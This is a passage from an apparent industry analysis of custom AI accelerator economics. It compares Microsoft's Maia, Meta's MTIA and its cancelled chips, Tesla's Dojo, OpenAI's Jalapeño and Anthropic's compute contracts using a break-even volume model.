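InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that practitioners doubted the efficiency claim, and Microsoft's own numbers give some reason for caution. Microsoft says the Maia 300 does more than twice as much work per watt as the Maia 200. If the Maia 300 beats the GPUs by 40% on the same job, the Maia 200 must do less than 70% as much work per watt as the GPUs. Yet Microsoft also says the Maia 200 produces up to 1.7 times as much per watt as leading GPU systems on the AI features in Teams and Copilot. Both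 can be true only if the comparisons used different jobs or different GPUs. Tokens per megawatt also depend on how fast each user gets an answer, because a system that serves many people at once, more slowly, usually produces more tokens from the same power.

### When electricity is the limit

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, cites an estimate that Microsoft pays around $100 per megawatt-hour, which comes to about $850 million a year for a gigawatt of GPUs. A chip with 40% more output per megawatt would cut that bill by about $240 million for the same work, a small saving compared with the tens of billions that the hardware costs.

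The calculation changes when a company can't get more power, because a more efficient chip then gives it more computing to sell from each gigawatt it has. Lockwood discusses revenues of $30 billion and $150 billion a year per gigawatt, but warns that they won't last, because one analysis found that the value of a GPU's output falls 70–80% in two years. The table assumes that this value halves every year for five years, and that a company can sell all the extra output at the going price. It compares the gain from 40% more output with the $13 billion per gigawatt that The Next Platform's figures suggest a buyer saves with custom chips.

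| First-year revenue per gigawatt | Revenue over five years | Value of 40% more output | Output a chip needs, relative to Nvidia's, for the $13 billion saving to be worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $58 billion | $23 billion | 78% |
| $150 billion | $291 billion | $116 billion | 96% |

Even at the lower revenue, 40% more output is worth much more than the savings from cheaper hardware. At the higher revenue, a custom chip that produces 5% less than Nvidia's from the same power is less profitable than buying Nvidia's. Without a power limit, the threshold would be 74% in both rows, because the company could make up the lost output by building more data centres.

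Jensen Huang has argued that a cheap chip can still be a bad choice for a company short of power. The same argument favours a company's own chip if it is more efficient than Nvidia's, as Microsoft says Maia 300 is. If the 40% figure holds up, Maia 300 would be worth installing even if it cost as much as a GPU. But if the figure reflects a favourable choice of workload or rival chip, Microsoft could use its limited power on the wrong chips.

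### What a late chip costs

A delay hurts a custom chip because Nvidia will have released better chips by the time it arrives. In the break-even formula, this lowers *q*, the share of a merchant chip's work that the custom chip can do. The delay has little effect on the cost of making the chip.

The example values from Section 2 are a design cost of $500 million, a merchant price of $68,000 and a manufacturing cost of $42,000 per custom chip. Suppose the custom chip does 90% of the work of the Nvidia generation it was designed to compete with, so the buyer needs 222,000 custom chips to replace 200,000 merchant chips. Suppose also that it arrives a year late, when a new Nvidia chip does 30% or 50% more work for the same price.

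| Nvidia chip on sale when the custom chip arrives | *q* | Cost of replacing one Nvidia chip | Break-even volume (Nvidia chips replaced) | Result for this buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The generation it was designed to compete with | 0.90 | $46,700 | about 23,000 | saves $3.8 billion |
| Next generation, 30% more work | 0.69 | $60,700 | about 68,000 | saves $0.6 billion |
| Next generation, 50% more work | 0.60 | $70,000 | none | loses $0.8 billion |

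In the second row, the custom chip still saves money, but the delay has cost the buyer $3.1 billion, over six times what it spent on the design. In the third row, the buyer should abandon the chip even though it has already paid for the design, because manufacturing it would lose another $270 million. Nvidia usually charges more for a new generation, which reduces these losses, so they depend on how much more work the new generation does per dollar.

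By the same reasoning, the Maia 200 could lose its advantage quickly. Its claimed 30% lead in performance per dollar disappears once Nvidia's performance per dollar rises by 30%. Nvidia says its Vera Rubin system can cut the cost of a token to a tenth of its cost on the GB200 and produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt. These are the seller's best-case figures, but a small fraction of that improvement would erase the Maia 200's lead.

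The Maia 300 has a similar problem, even if it comes on time. Nvidia's GB300 is the obvious comparison in 2026, but the Maia 300 won't enter production until 2027, after Vera Rubin. AWS reports a gain of two and a half times for Vera Rubin over the GB300. If that gain is per GPU and the Maia 300 has a 40% advantage over the GB300, the Maia 300 would match Vera Rubin per megawatt only if Vera Rubin drew about 1.8 times as much power per GPU as the GB300. Microsoft's claim would be much stronger if its unnamed "leading" systems included Vera Rubin, but then it would be odd for Microsoft not to have said so.

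Chips also earn less over time. If the value of computing halves each year, a chip installed a year late brings in half as much over its life. Andrew Wall, who leads the Maia programme, told Techzine that he expects the Maia 200 to stay useful for four or five years. It may well keep running that long, but on the same assumption its fifth year would bring in only about 6% as much as its first. A company that is short of chips may still want an old one, which is the best argument for installing a chip that arrives late.

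A late chip also weakens Microsoft's position with Nvidia. In the example, a buyer with a finished design could refuse to pay more than about $46,700 for a merchant chip. A year later, it would pay up to $60,700 for the new merchant chip.

### What OpenAI's designs add

Microsoft also has access to OpenAI's chip designs. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that this access covered all of OpenAI's work on chips and computing systems except consumer devices. He said Microsoft would first build what OpenAI had designed for itself and then extend those designs. OpenAI has since unveiled its first chip, which it designed with Broadcom.

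Saving on the design cost, which is only $500 a chip over a million chips, is probably the smallest benefit. A better fit with the models is worth more, since raising *q* from 0.80 to 0.85 in the same example cuts the cost of replacing a merchant chip by about $3,100. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its customers, so it could use what OpenAI's engineers know about the needs of future models to make the next Maia run them faster. It might also learn of a change early enough to avoid another redesign like the one that reportedly delayed Braga.

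If a future Maia were late, Microsoft could also order a version of OpenAI's chip instead of buying only from Nvidia. But rights to OpenAI's work don't necessarily cover Broadcom's ready-made circuits, so Microsoft would probably have to deal with Broadcom as well. Microsoft would also need manufacturing capacity, and an order for OpenAI's design could compete with Maia for the same wafers and memory.

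## Meta and Tesla, two programmes with cancelled chips

Microsoft kept its first chips even though they came late. Meta and Tesla have each abandoned a chip after years of work and then relied more on outside suppliers.

### The chip that Meta dropped in 2022

Until 2022, Meta ran most of its AI on ordinary processors, helped by an inference chip of its own design. Reuters (2023) reported that by 2021 this combination was slower and less efficient than GPUs, which could also run a wider range of models. Meta had planned to install its chip on a large scale in 2022, but cancelled the plan and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs that year. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the chip had failed in a small trial.

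Meta presented its first Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA) in 2023, which may have been the same chip. Paul and Nellis reported that Meta admitted the chip struggled with complex AI models, although it ran simpler ones more efficiently than competitors' chips and drew only 25 watts. In the break-even formula, *q* was high for the models Meta used when it designed the chip and low for the ones it wanted to run later. Meta had plenty of volume, but more volume doesn't help when *q* is too low.

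The switch to GPUs cost Meta far more than designing a chip. Its data centres needed 24 to 32 times as much networking capacity, as well as liquid cooling, so the company redesigned them and paused or cancelled construction at four sites. Its capital spending rose by about $4 billion a quarter. The failed chip accounts for only part of this, since Meta had also been slow to move its AI work off ordinary processors.

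### Ranking ads and posts

Meta had more success with chips for ranking and recommendation, the work of continuously predicting which posts or advertisements billions of users will respond to. By March 2026 it had installed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, according to Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026). That month Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, said the company used custom chips most for ranking and recommendation, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Plans to Develop Custom Chips to Train Its AI Models* (2026).

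This work meets nearly all the conditions for a custom chip. The volume is very large, and Meta controls both the models and the software. PyTorch began at Meta. The company can run the same model on GPUs and MTIA chips at once, so a disappointing chip doesn't interrupt a product. TechSpot notes that Meta uses MTIA only for its own work, so it doesn't have to persuade outsiders to adopt the chips.

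The difficulty is that Meta now has a second large workload, language models, with different needs from its recommendation models. The research firm SemiAnalysis explains in *Meta's Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset* (Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin, 2026) that recommendation models look up stored descriptions of users, posts and ads in very large tables. This takes a lot of ordinary memory and help from general-purpose processors. Language models mainly need fast memory beside the accelerator.

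For Nvidia's GB200 generation, Meta ordered a single server design for both its language models and its other workloads. It had one GPU for each general-purpose processor, where the standard version had two. Ma and colleagues calculate that Meta's version cost 14% more to own and run, and that its extra processors and memory were of no use to the language-model teams. They estimate that the decision cost Meta billions of dollars. Meta bought the standard version of the next generation.

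### Olympus and Rivos

Meta also wanted to train its largest AI models on its own chip, Olympus. It bought the chip start-up Rivos in late 2025, partly to get technology for Olympus. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thought the in-house work was going too slowly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Is Said to Acquire Chips Startup Rivos to Push AI Effort*, though a Meta spokesperson disputed this.

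Meta then cancelled Olympus. Ma and colleagues say it did so because the design was too ambitious in how it combined and packaged its parts, and because the software was far from ready. Rivos's technology worked more like an Nvidia GPU than MTIA does, which might eventually have made the chip easier to program, but it also meant Meta could reuse less of the software it had already written. Bloomingbit's *Meta signs AI chip deal with Google after Nvidia and AMD* adds that Meta scrapped one version of another chip, Iris.

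The purchase cost more than $2.5 billion, according to Ma and colleagues. One benefit was that Meta could manage manufacturing and testing without a partner such as Broadcom. But they estimate that Meta could have built a team for that at perhaps $100 million a year, so the purchase price would have paid for the team for 25 years.

The Information's *Meta Bought Rivos to Accelerate Its AI Chip Push. It Isn’t Working* draws on interviews with 11 current and former employees. Some engineers from Rivos waited about three months for work they considered meaningful. They argued with Meta's existing chip team over whose technology to use, and in May 2026 Meta laid off about 125 of the 450 people who had come from Rivos. Employees also blamed Meta's performance reviews, which take place every six months and reward quick individual results, while a chip takes a team several years to develop.

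A Meta spokesperson said the programme was going well and that Meta changes its plans as it learns what its AI models need. Changing plans is reasonable when models change, but Ma and colleagues write that Meta has cancelled work so often that some suppliers now give priority to Amazon's and Google's designs.

Phoebe, the replacement for Olympus, can handle only smaller training jobs. The Information reported in June that Meta planned to send the finished design for manufacturing in the second quarter of 2027, one quarter later than previously planned. In July, Ma and colleagues gave the date as 2028 and wrote that some people inside Meta thought the company could eventually cancel Phoebe too.

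Olympus lacked software and a settled team. Meta did have enough volume for the chip, since it trains very large models and spends tens of billions of dollars a year on hardware. But The Information describes a growing gap between Meta's technology and Nvidia's, so a training chip that arrived two years later would have faced a much stronger competitor.

### A new chip every six months

Meta's next chips are mainly for inference, and three of the four in its March 2026 plan suit generative AI.

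| Chip | Main purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | training ranking models | in production by March 2026 |
| MTIA 400 | ranking and generative AI | passed laboratory tests by March 2026 |
| MTIA 450 (Arke) | generative AI inference | under test in September 2026, large-scale use planned for early 2027 |
| MTIA 500 | generative AI inference | large-scale use planned for 2027 |

*Meta to deploy custom Arke and Astrid AI chips in 2027* (The News International, 2026) reports the code name and the September test. *Meta to put AI chip into production in September* (Paul, Cherney and Nellis, 2026) reports that, according to an internal memo, Iris would go into production in September after six weeks of testing found no major problems. Iris is probably the MTIA 400, the only one of the four chips whose stage of development fits.

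The MTIA 450 has twice the memory speed of the 400, and the 500 adds another 50%. Meta calls memory speed the most important factor in generative AI inference. The faster memory also makes Meta more dependent on the three makers of high-bandwidth memory. The memo mentions a long-term supply agreement with Samsung.

Meta releases a chip about every six months to keep up with changing AI models. Its engineers write that a design often reaches production two years after they predicted what it would have to run. Releasing chips more often doesn't shorten that delay, but it keeps the newest chip closer to current needs. The prediction behind the newest chip is between two and two and a half years old, whereas it would be between two and four years old if Meta released a chip every two years.

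Designing four chips so quickly would normally be expensive, so Meta builds each one from several smaller dies that it can replace separately. The last three also fit the same racks. This approach limits how radical any one design can be, which may be an advantage after Olympus.

### Back to Broadcom

Rivos had offered Meta a way to rely less on Broadcom. In April 2026, Meta instead agreed to develop several more generations of chips with Broadcom, which will help with design, packaging and networking. Meta committed to more than 1 gigawatt in the first phase, with several gigawatts to follow (Meta, 2026). The agreement runs to 2029 and includes chips made on a 2-nanometre process, according to The Next Web's *Meta and Broadcom extend their AI chip deal to 2029* (2026).

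Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, left Meta's board because of the size of the deal and now advises Meta on its chip plans. He is well placed to know what Meta needs, and his company profits from what Meta decides to build. By the hold-up argument, Meta should want another partner. Liu (2026), *Meta, MediaTek, TSMC push AI chips to challenge Google*, cites industry sources who named Qualcomm, Arm and MediaTek alongside Broadcom but did not say what each would do.

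One major bank estimated that MTIA could save Meta $8.5 billion in 2027 (Duprey, 2026, *Meta Can Save $8.5 Billion in 2027*). The Next Platform's rough figures suggest that a gigawatt of custom chips costs $13 billion less than a gigawatt of Nvidia hardware. At that rate, Meta would need to install about 0.65 gigawatts to save $8.5 billion. That is less than the first phase of the Broadcom agreement, so the estimate is plausible if the chips arrive on time and do as much work per watt as Nvidia's.

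### Renting a competitor's chip

Even then, MTIA would be a small part of Meta's computing. According to the memo that Paul and colleagues saw, Meta plans 7 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and 14 gigawatts in 2027. The first gigawatt of chips under the Broadcom agreement would be about 7% of the 2027 figure. Most of the rest will come from other companies.

| Source | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (MTIA) | more than 1 gigawatt at first | agreement until 2029 |
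| Nvidia | tens of billions of dollars | agreement of February 2026 |
| AMD | up to 6 gigawatts | agreement of February 2026 |
| Google TPUs through Crux AI | 375 megawatts for five years | close to agreement in December 2026 |
| Google Cloud | possibly tens of billions of dollars | close to agreement in December 2026 |

Meta signed the Nvidia and AMD deals within a week of each other, and a deal for Google's chips followed almost immediately. News that it had dropped Olympus came out in the same month. In 2022, Nvidia was Meta's only realistic alternative to its own chip. By 2026 Meta could also turn to AMD and Google, so the cancellation hurt its bargaining position less than it would have in 2022.

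Google's TPUs already run in Meta's own data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*, and the Crux AI lease would give Meta more. Faisal and IT之家's *消息称Meta接近达成数百亿美元协议，拟从Crux AI租赁谷歌TPU* (2026) repeat Bloomberg's report that the lease would be worth tens of billions of dollars. At Morgan Stanley's implied price of $26 billion per gigawatt, 375 megawatts of TPUs would cost just under $10 billion. Meta would therefore pay at least twice the price of the hardware, and the difference would cover the building, electricity, financing and Crux AI's profit.

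A lease makes sense for a company that is short of data centres or unsure what it will need in five years. It also means paying mark-ups to Broadcom, Google and Crux AI, when MTIA was meant to avoid paying one to Nvidia. Meta would also rely on Google, its competitor in advertising and AI models, for part of its capacity.

### Tesla's Dojo

Tesla's chip programme has had a success and a failure. The success is an inference chip that Tesla designed, which has run the driving software in its cars since 2019. Tesla sells more than 1.5 million cars a year and puts two of the chips in each, so it uses over 3 million chips a year. The chip runs only the driving software, which Tesla writes itself.

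Dojo was a computer for training that driving software on video from the cars. Tesla presented Dojo's processor, the D1, in 2021. TSMC made the chip on a 7-nanometre process, and each D1 had 354 small cores that passed data directly to their neighbours. Tesla joined 25 D1s into a training tile so that data could move between chips almost as easily as within one.

The D1 had no high-bandwidth memory of its own. Each chip had 440 megabytes of memory on the processor, or 11 gigabytes per tile, while a single Maia 200 has 216 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. Dojo kept its larger memory on separate cards at the edge of the tiles. This design is very fast when the data fits on the tile but awkward when a model is too large to fit.

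In 2023 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that Tesla might not need Dojo if Nvidia could deliver enough GPUs. In January 2024 he called it a long shot worth taking because the payoff could be very high. Tesla kept buying Nvidia hardware throughout. In July 2025 Musk still expected the second version, Dojo 2, to run at scale in 2026, with computing power equal to about 100,000 H100s.

Musk closed the Dojo project in August 2025. About 20 engineers had left for a start-up, DensityAI, and Peter Bannon, who led Dojo, was leaving too. Musk called Dojo 2 "an evolutionary dead end". He wrote on X that it made no sense for Tesla to divide its resources between two quite different chip designs, and that its next inference chips, the AI5 and AI6, would also be good enough for training.

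The expected production volumes support his reasoning. An H100 does a little less than half as much 8-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's B200, so Dojo 2 at full scale would have replaced roughly 40,000 B200s. A $500 million design cost would come to about $12,500 per B200 replaced, compared with $500 a chip for Microsoft's planned million Maia chips. Tesla can spread the AI6's design cost over cars, robots and training computers. It would accept a lower *q* in training to do without a design team it could barely keep staffed.

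Shortages of staff and volume therefore explain the closure better than a changing workload does, although the D1's small memory may have made the project harder to defend. The main evidence is Musk's own account, and because he closed the project, he had an interest in describing the alternative as better.

The closure left Tesla dependent on outside factories. In July 2025 Samsung had disclosed a $16.5 billion manufacturing contract that runs to the end of 2033, and Musk said Samsung's new plant in Texas would make the AI6. The contract averages about $2 billion a year, though Musk expected the final amount to be several times larger. By comparison, Google spent $12–13 billion on TPUs in 2025.

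In January 2026, with the AI5 design in good shape, Musk announced that Tesla would resume work on Dojo 3. He intends it for computing in space, which is very different from Dojo's original purpose.

### A factory of their own

In January 2026 Musk also told investors that Tesla would have to build a chip factory because suppliers would not be able to meet its needs in three or four years. In March he launched the factory project, Terafab, for Tesla and SpaceX. It is meant to make logic chips and memory and package them in one place. The stated aim is to produce enough chips each year to draw a terawatt of power, about 70 times the total capacity Meta plans to have in 2027.

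Every other buyer in this comparison designs chips but doesn't manufacture them, so it still has to bid for wafers, memory and packaging when they are scarce. A factory would make Musk's companies suppliers in that market.

The objections are also strong. An advanced plant costs tens of billions of dollars and is hard to run at an economic yield. The plant would still depend on ASML for extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Grossman and Hart's model also favours leaving plants to the companies with the process knowledge. Musk's companies seem to have accepted some of these objections, since Intel, which has made chips for decades, joined the project in April 2026.

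Time may be the biggest problem, because a plant takes years to build and more to reach good yields, and the present shortage could be over by then. A failed chip design costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the buyer can then go back to Nvidia, as Meta did. A half-used factory keeps costing money, and few other companies could use it without adapting their chips to its process.

### Chips that disappear quietly

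Tesla had promoted Dojo in public since 2021, so it could hardly close the project unnoticed. Meta's failures mostly became known through unnamed employees. Reuters reported the 2022 cancellation the following year, and Meta declined to confirm it. Meta's March 2026 history of MTIA covers the chips from the MTIA 100 to the MTIA 500 but leaves out the cancelled rollout and Olympus.

Even less is known about other projects. Meta reportedly asked Samsung's chip-design division to stop work on a custom chip in 2026, but Farooqui (2026) could not establish why in *Meta reportedly ends custom chip development work with Samsung*. Meta had earlier given up on custom chips for its augmented-reality glasses and switched to Qualcomm's standard ones, according to Fortune (2024). Google and Amazon may have abandoned designs that nobody has reported.

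Unreported cancellations make custom chips look safer than they are. Suppose companies start ten chips and finish five. If all five successes but only two of the five failures become public, an observer would calculate a success rate of 71% (five of seven), when the true rate is 50%.

The break-even formula can account for the risk of cancellation. If a design has a 50% chance of reaching production, a buyer has to pay for two designs on average to get one into production. With the values from Section 2 and a *q* of 0.8, the break-even volume doubles from about 32,000 merchant chips to about 65,000. The difference would matter little to Meta and Google, but a company with Dojo's planned volume would go from a small saving to a loss.

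## OpenAI and Anthropic, AI developers that order their own chips

OpenAI and Anthropic have rented almost all of their computing, whereas Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Tesla all owned the data centres or cars in which their chips would run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, mostly rented Nvidia chips, and Anthropic between 1.1 and 1.3 million.

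That is easily enough use to justify a chip. OpenAI's total equals about 690,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, more than twenty times the break-even volume of 32,000 in Section 2. But a renter needs somebody else to buy and house the chips. A cloud company that buys Nvidia chips for one tenant can rent them to another if the tenant leaves, but few other tenants could use OpenAI's chip. The host will therefore want a long commitment before it invests, like the owner of the printing press in Klein and colleagues' example.

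### OpenAI's chip

In October 2025 OpenAI and Broadcom announced a partnership to install 10 gigawatts of accelerators. OpenAI would design the chips and Broadcom would handle manufacturing and deployment, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Partners With Broadcom to Build Its Own AI Chip*. The companies planned to install racks from the second half of 2026 until 2029. They disclosed no financial terms, according to Converge Digest.

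Ten gigawatts is about five times the total capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. At The Next Platform's rough price of $37 billion per gigawatt, it would cost $370 billion, 23 times what OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year. The partnership is therefore better read as a plan that depends on OpenAI's growth and outside lenders than as an order for 10 gigawatts of chips.

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, appeared in June 2026 and is for inference. According to OpenAI (2026), Broadcom turned the design into a manufacturable chip and supplied the networking, while the electronics manufacturer Celestica supplied the boards and racks. TSMC makes the processor on a 3-nanometre process.

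*OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had only engineering samples of its chip, and that production would increase gradually during 2027, with most of that output coming at the end of the year. A week later, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said his company had started shipping the chip, according to *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026). Both accounts can be true if the first shipments were small, and OpenAI itself expected only a limited number of systems in 2026.

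Its next goal is 100 megawatts. A group of 128 Jalapeño chips, with the processors that support them, draws about 160 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts would take about 80,000 chips. The full 10 gigawatts would take about 8 million if later generations drew the same power per chip.

### Better than which Nvidia chip?

In the first published tests of Jalapeño, Shan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis found that on several open-source models it produced more tokens per megawatt than every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test. Tan, whose company sells the chip, said it could run leading models at half the cost of a GPU.

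Those comparisons are mostly with Nvidia's Blackwell generation, but Jalapeño will reach data centres alongside the newer Vera Rubin. Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño still produced more tokens per megawatt than the best public Rubin results, but almost the same number per dollar. If that remained true, OpenAI would save no money by making the chip and could not recover the design cost at any volume. It would gain more tokens from the same amount of power, which Shan and colleagues say limits OpenAI more than its budget does.

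The cost comparison could still move in OpenAI's favour. Nvidia's results used speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them, but Jalapeño's did not. Shan and colleagues estimate that the technique cuts the cost per token by a factor of three to five. But Rubin's software is also immature, so Nvidia's results should improve too.

OpenAI supplied all the numbers, though Shan and colleagues watched the runs in its laboratory. The tests used single questions with short answers. Long sessions with AI agents put more strain on a system's memory and networking, and nobody had yet published results for Jalapeño on such sessions.

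OpenAI still depends on merchant chips for training, even with its own Jalapeño chip. Richard Ho, who runs OpenAI's hardware programme, said the company would continue to need Nvidia, AMD and the start-up Cerebras as suppliers, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

### Whether others can buy it

Ho told Axios that OpenAI needed so many of the chips that he couldn't imagine when it would be able to sell any. A day earlier, CFi.CN's *AI万亿芯片市场爆发 英伟达面临云巨头自研围堵* (2026) had reported that OpenAI might eventually open the chip to other companies. In October, after both reports, Oracle announced that it planned to offer OpenAI's chips through its cloud, which suggests that outsiders may at least be able to rent them.

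Microsoft was expected to buy 40% of the chips, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference*. Microsoft could use them to run OpenAI's models, so the purchase would not necessarily make OpenAI a chip seller in the way Google is.

Jalapeño's design would not prevent outside sales. Tan described the chip as optimised for OpenAI's own workloads, but Shan and colleagues call it a general inference chip and have good evidence for this. The chip ran DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that uses a memory-saving method for which OpenAI had no code before the test.

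### AI in the design process

OpenAI says Jalapeño took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the foundry, and that the company's own models sped up parts of the work. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told CNBC that the size of the effect "was very surprising to us", according to All About Circuits.

Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. Google's first TPU, a much simpler chip, took 15 months including manufacture and installation. OpenAI did not publish an estimate of how long the job would have taken without AI, so the nine-month figure doesn't measure how much time the models saved. The most specific claim is that AI assistance made one group of the chip's arithmetic circuits 8% smaller and another 10% smaller.

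Break-even volume is proportional to design cost, so halving the design cost halves the break-even volume. The table uses the values from Section 2, a merchant price of $68,000 and a production cost of $42,000 per custom chip.

| Design cost | Break-even at *q* = 0.65 | Break-even at *q* = 0.8 | Break-even at *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | about 148,000 | about 32,000 | about 23,000 |
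| $250 million | about 74,000 | about 16,000 | about 12,000 |
| $100 million | about 30,000 | about 6,500 | about 4,700 |

Cheaper design matters most to companies that are now too small to make their own chips. If designing a chip cost $100 million, a buyer of 10,000 merchant chips could credibly threaten to replace them with its own. It would still have to find a foundry willing to take a small order.

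A buyer as large as OpenAI gains much more from a higher *q* than from a lower design cost. AI can raise *q* by improving the software, and the evidence from Jalapeño is stronger here. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, writes many of the chip's kernels, the programs that carry out a model's arithmetic. Some have about 3,000 lines of hand-tuned code. The chip's output more than doubled in some tests in less than two weeks.

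Finishing sooner should also raise *q*, because the chip then competes with an older Nvidia generation. OpenAI has benefited little from this so far. It will have waited about two years after tape-out for most of its chips, longer than the design took. Nvidia can also use AI to design chips faster, which would lower *q* for everyone trying to replace Nvidia's chips.

### Anthropic's three kinds of chip

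Anthropic has bought computing from several suppliers for longer than OpenAI has. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 made up about half of Anthropic's capacity, measured by power, at the end of 2025. The rest was Google TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic says it trains and runs its Claude models on all three and matches each job to the chip that suits it best.

In April 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPU capacity starting in 2027, about 3.5 gigawatts according to Tom's Hardware. This is another way to get a custom chip, since Google has already paid for and tested the design.

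Anthropic does not have the cash to buy gigawatts of chips outright, so lenders finance them. According to Epoch AI, a company called AI XPV Platform borrowed $34.5 billion for the first gigawatt or so from funds run by the investment firm Apollo, from Blackstone and from banks. The company uses the money to buy TPU racks, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and repays the debt with the rent. Broadcom supports $30 billion of the loan, which lowered the interest rate.

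Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, instead of cash, for the quarterly fees an Anthropic subsidiary owes it for leased equipment. The notes carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic left a note unpaid for five years, it would owe about $1.56 for each dollar of rent. A hyperscaler that pays for its chips from its own profits avoids this interest.

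### Contracts, estimates and reports

Anthropic published the terms of many of its contracts in October 2026, before it sold shares to the public. OpenAI has published much less about its own. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts Anthropic's total commitments at $542–567 billion, while a Tom's Hardware headline gave $800 billion. The individual commitments are more informative than the total because some bind Anthropic much more tightly than others.

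| Arrangement | Size | What is firm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with Google, Amazon and Microsoft | at least $276.2 billion | signed; Anthropic owes the minimum even if it uses less |
| Anthropic with SpaceX, for Nvidia capacity | up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | signed; either side can cancel from early 2027 with 90 days' notice |
| Anthropic's data-centre leases | $125.2 billion over five years | signed |
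| Anthropic's TPU purchases for 2028–2031 | $125–150 billion | committed, but the amount is an estimate that depends on delivery and deployment |
| OpenAI with Broadcom | 10 gigawatts | announced; no financial terms |
| OpenAI's sales of Jalapeño to Microsoft | 40% of the chips | press report |
| Anthropic's chip with Samsung | unknown | press reports; Anthropic has confirmed only that it is building a design team |

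The first row comes from the amended prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The minimums are $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic can end these agreements only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

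The SpaceX contract is far easier to leave, which roughly fits the hold-up argument. SpaceX can rent Nvidia chips to other customers or use them for its own models, so it loses less if Anthropic leaves. Amazon would find it harder to find other uses for a gigawatt of Trainium chips. The Microsoft contract fits the argument less well, because it has a long minimum commitment even though Microsoft's cloud runs mostly on Nvidia hardware.

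Long-term purchase minimums also weaken Anthropic's outside option. Spread evenly over the rest of the contracts, the three minimums average about $37 billion a year. Anthropic's computing bill was $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or $22 billion at an annual rate. A chip of its own could therefore save money only on capacity beyond what it has already promised to buy.

### A chip of Anthropic's own

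Reports of an Anthropic chip became firmer during 2026. In April, *Anthropic weighs building its own AI chips, sources say* (Reuters, 2026) described an early idea, prompted by the chip shortage, that had no dedicated team, and said Anthropic might still decide only to buy chips. At the start of July, *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had still not committed to a design. Twelve days later, *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer* (Zafar, 2026) repeated a report that Samsung had won the contract and would use its 2-nanometre process.

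Anthropic confirmed in August that it was building a chip-design team, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Confirms It Is Building An In-House Chip Team For Claude* (2026). CFi.CN reported that it has hired chip specialists from Google. Anthropic is also designing an inference chip with a partner, and Samsung is the reported manufacturer, according to Martindale's *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (2026).

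An inference chip would serve only part of Anthropic's needs. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on research and development, and less than a third on serving customers. The spending on customers is still enough to justify the cost of a chip. At the first-half rate, a third of the bill would be about $6 billion a year. Cutting that by a fifth would save $1.2 billion, more than twice the $500 million that *Anthropic Eyes Custom Chips Amid $30B Claude Surge* gives as the cost of designing a custom chip. Research also involves a lot of inference, so the chip might be useful there too.

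Timing is a bigger problem. If Anthropic started in August 2026 and matched OpenAI's pace, it would finish a design around the end of 2027 and get most of its chips around the end of 2029. By then, the shortage Reuters reported may be over, and Anthropic will have received many more TPUs. 22V Research (2026), which advises investors, expects custom chips from Broadcom to make up more than 70% of Anthropic's computing by the end of the decade.

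Samsung may be the most useful part of the plan. A new design made by TSMC would compete with other companies' chips for the same wafers and packaging, whereas Samsung could provide capacity that Anthropic's other suppliers aren't already using. The risk is that Samsung has a much smaller share of leading-edge chip manufacturing than TSMC.

### Paying a rival to compete

A buyer that wants an alternative to Nvidia can also support another chip seller. AMD sells the most direct substitutes for Nvidia's GPUs, but they are worth less to a customer whose software runs only on Nvidia's. A large customer that commits to AMD in advance gives AMD a reason to invest in better chips and software, and AMD can give the customer shares in return.

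AMD made such a deal with OpenAI in October 2025, a week before the Broadcom announcement. It agreed to supply 6 gigawatts of accelerators over several years and gave OpenAI a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as its purchases grow, provided AMD's share price reaches certain levels. Meta received a warrant of the same size with its own 6-gigawatt agreement in February 2026.

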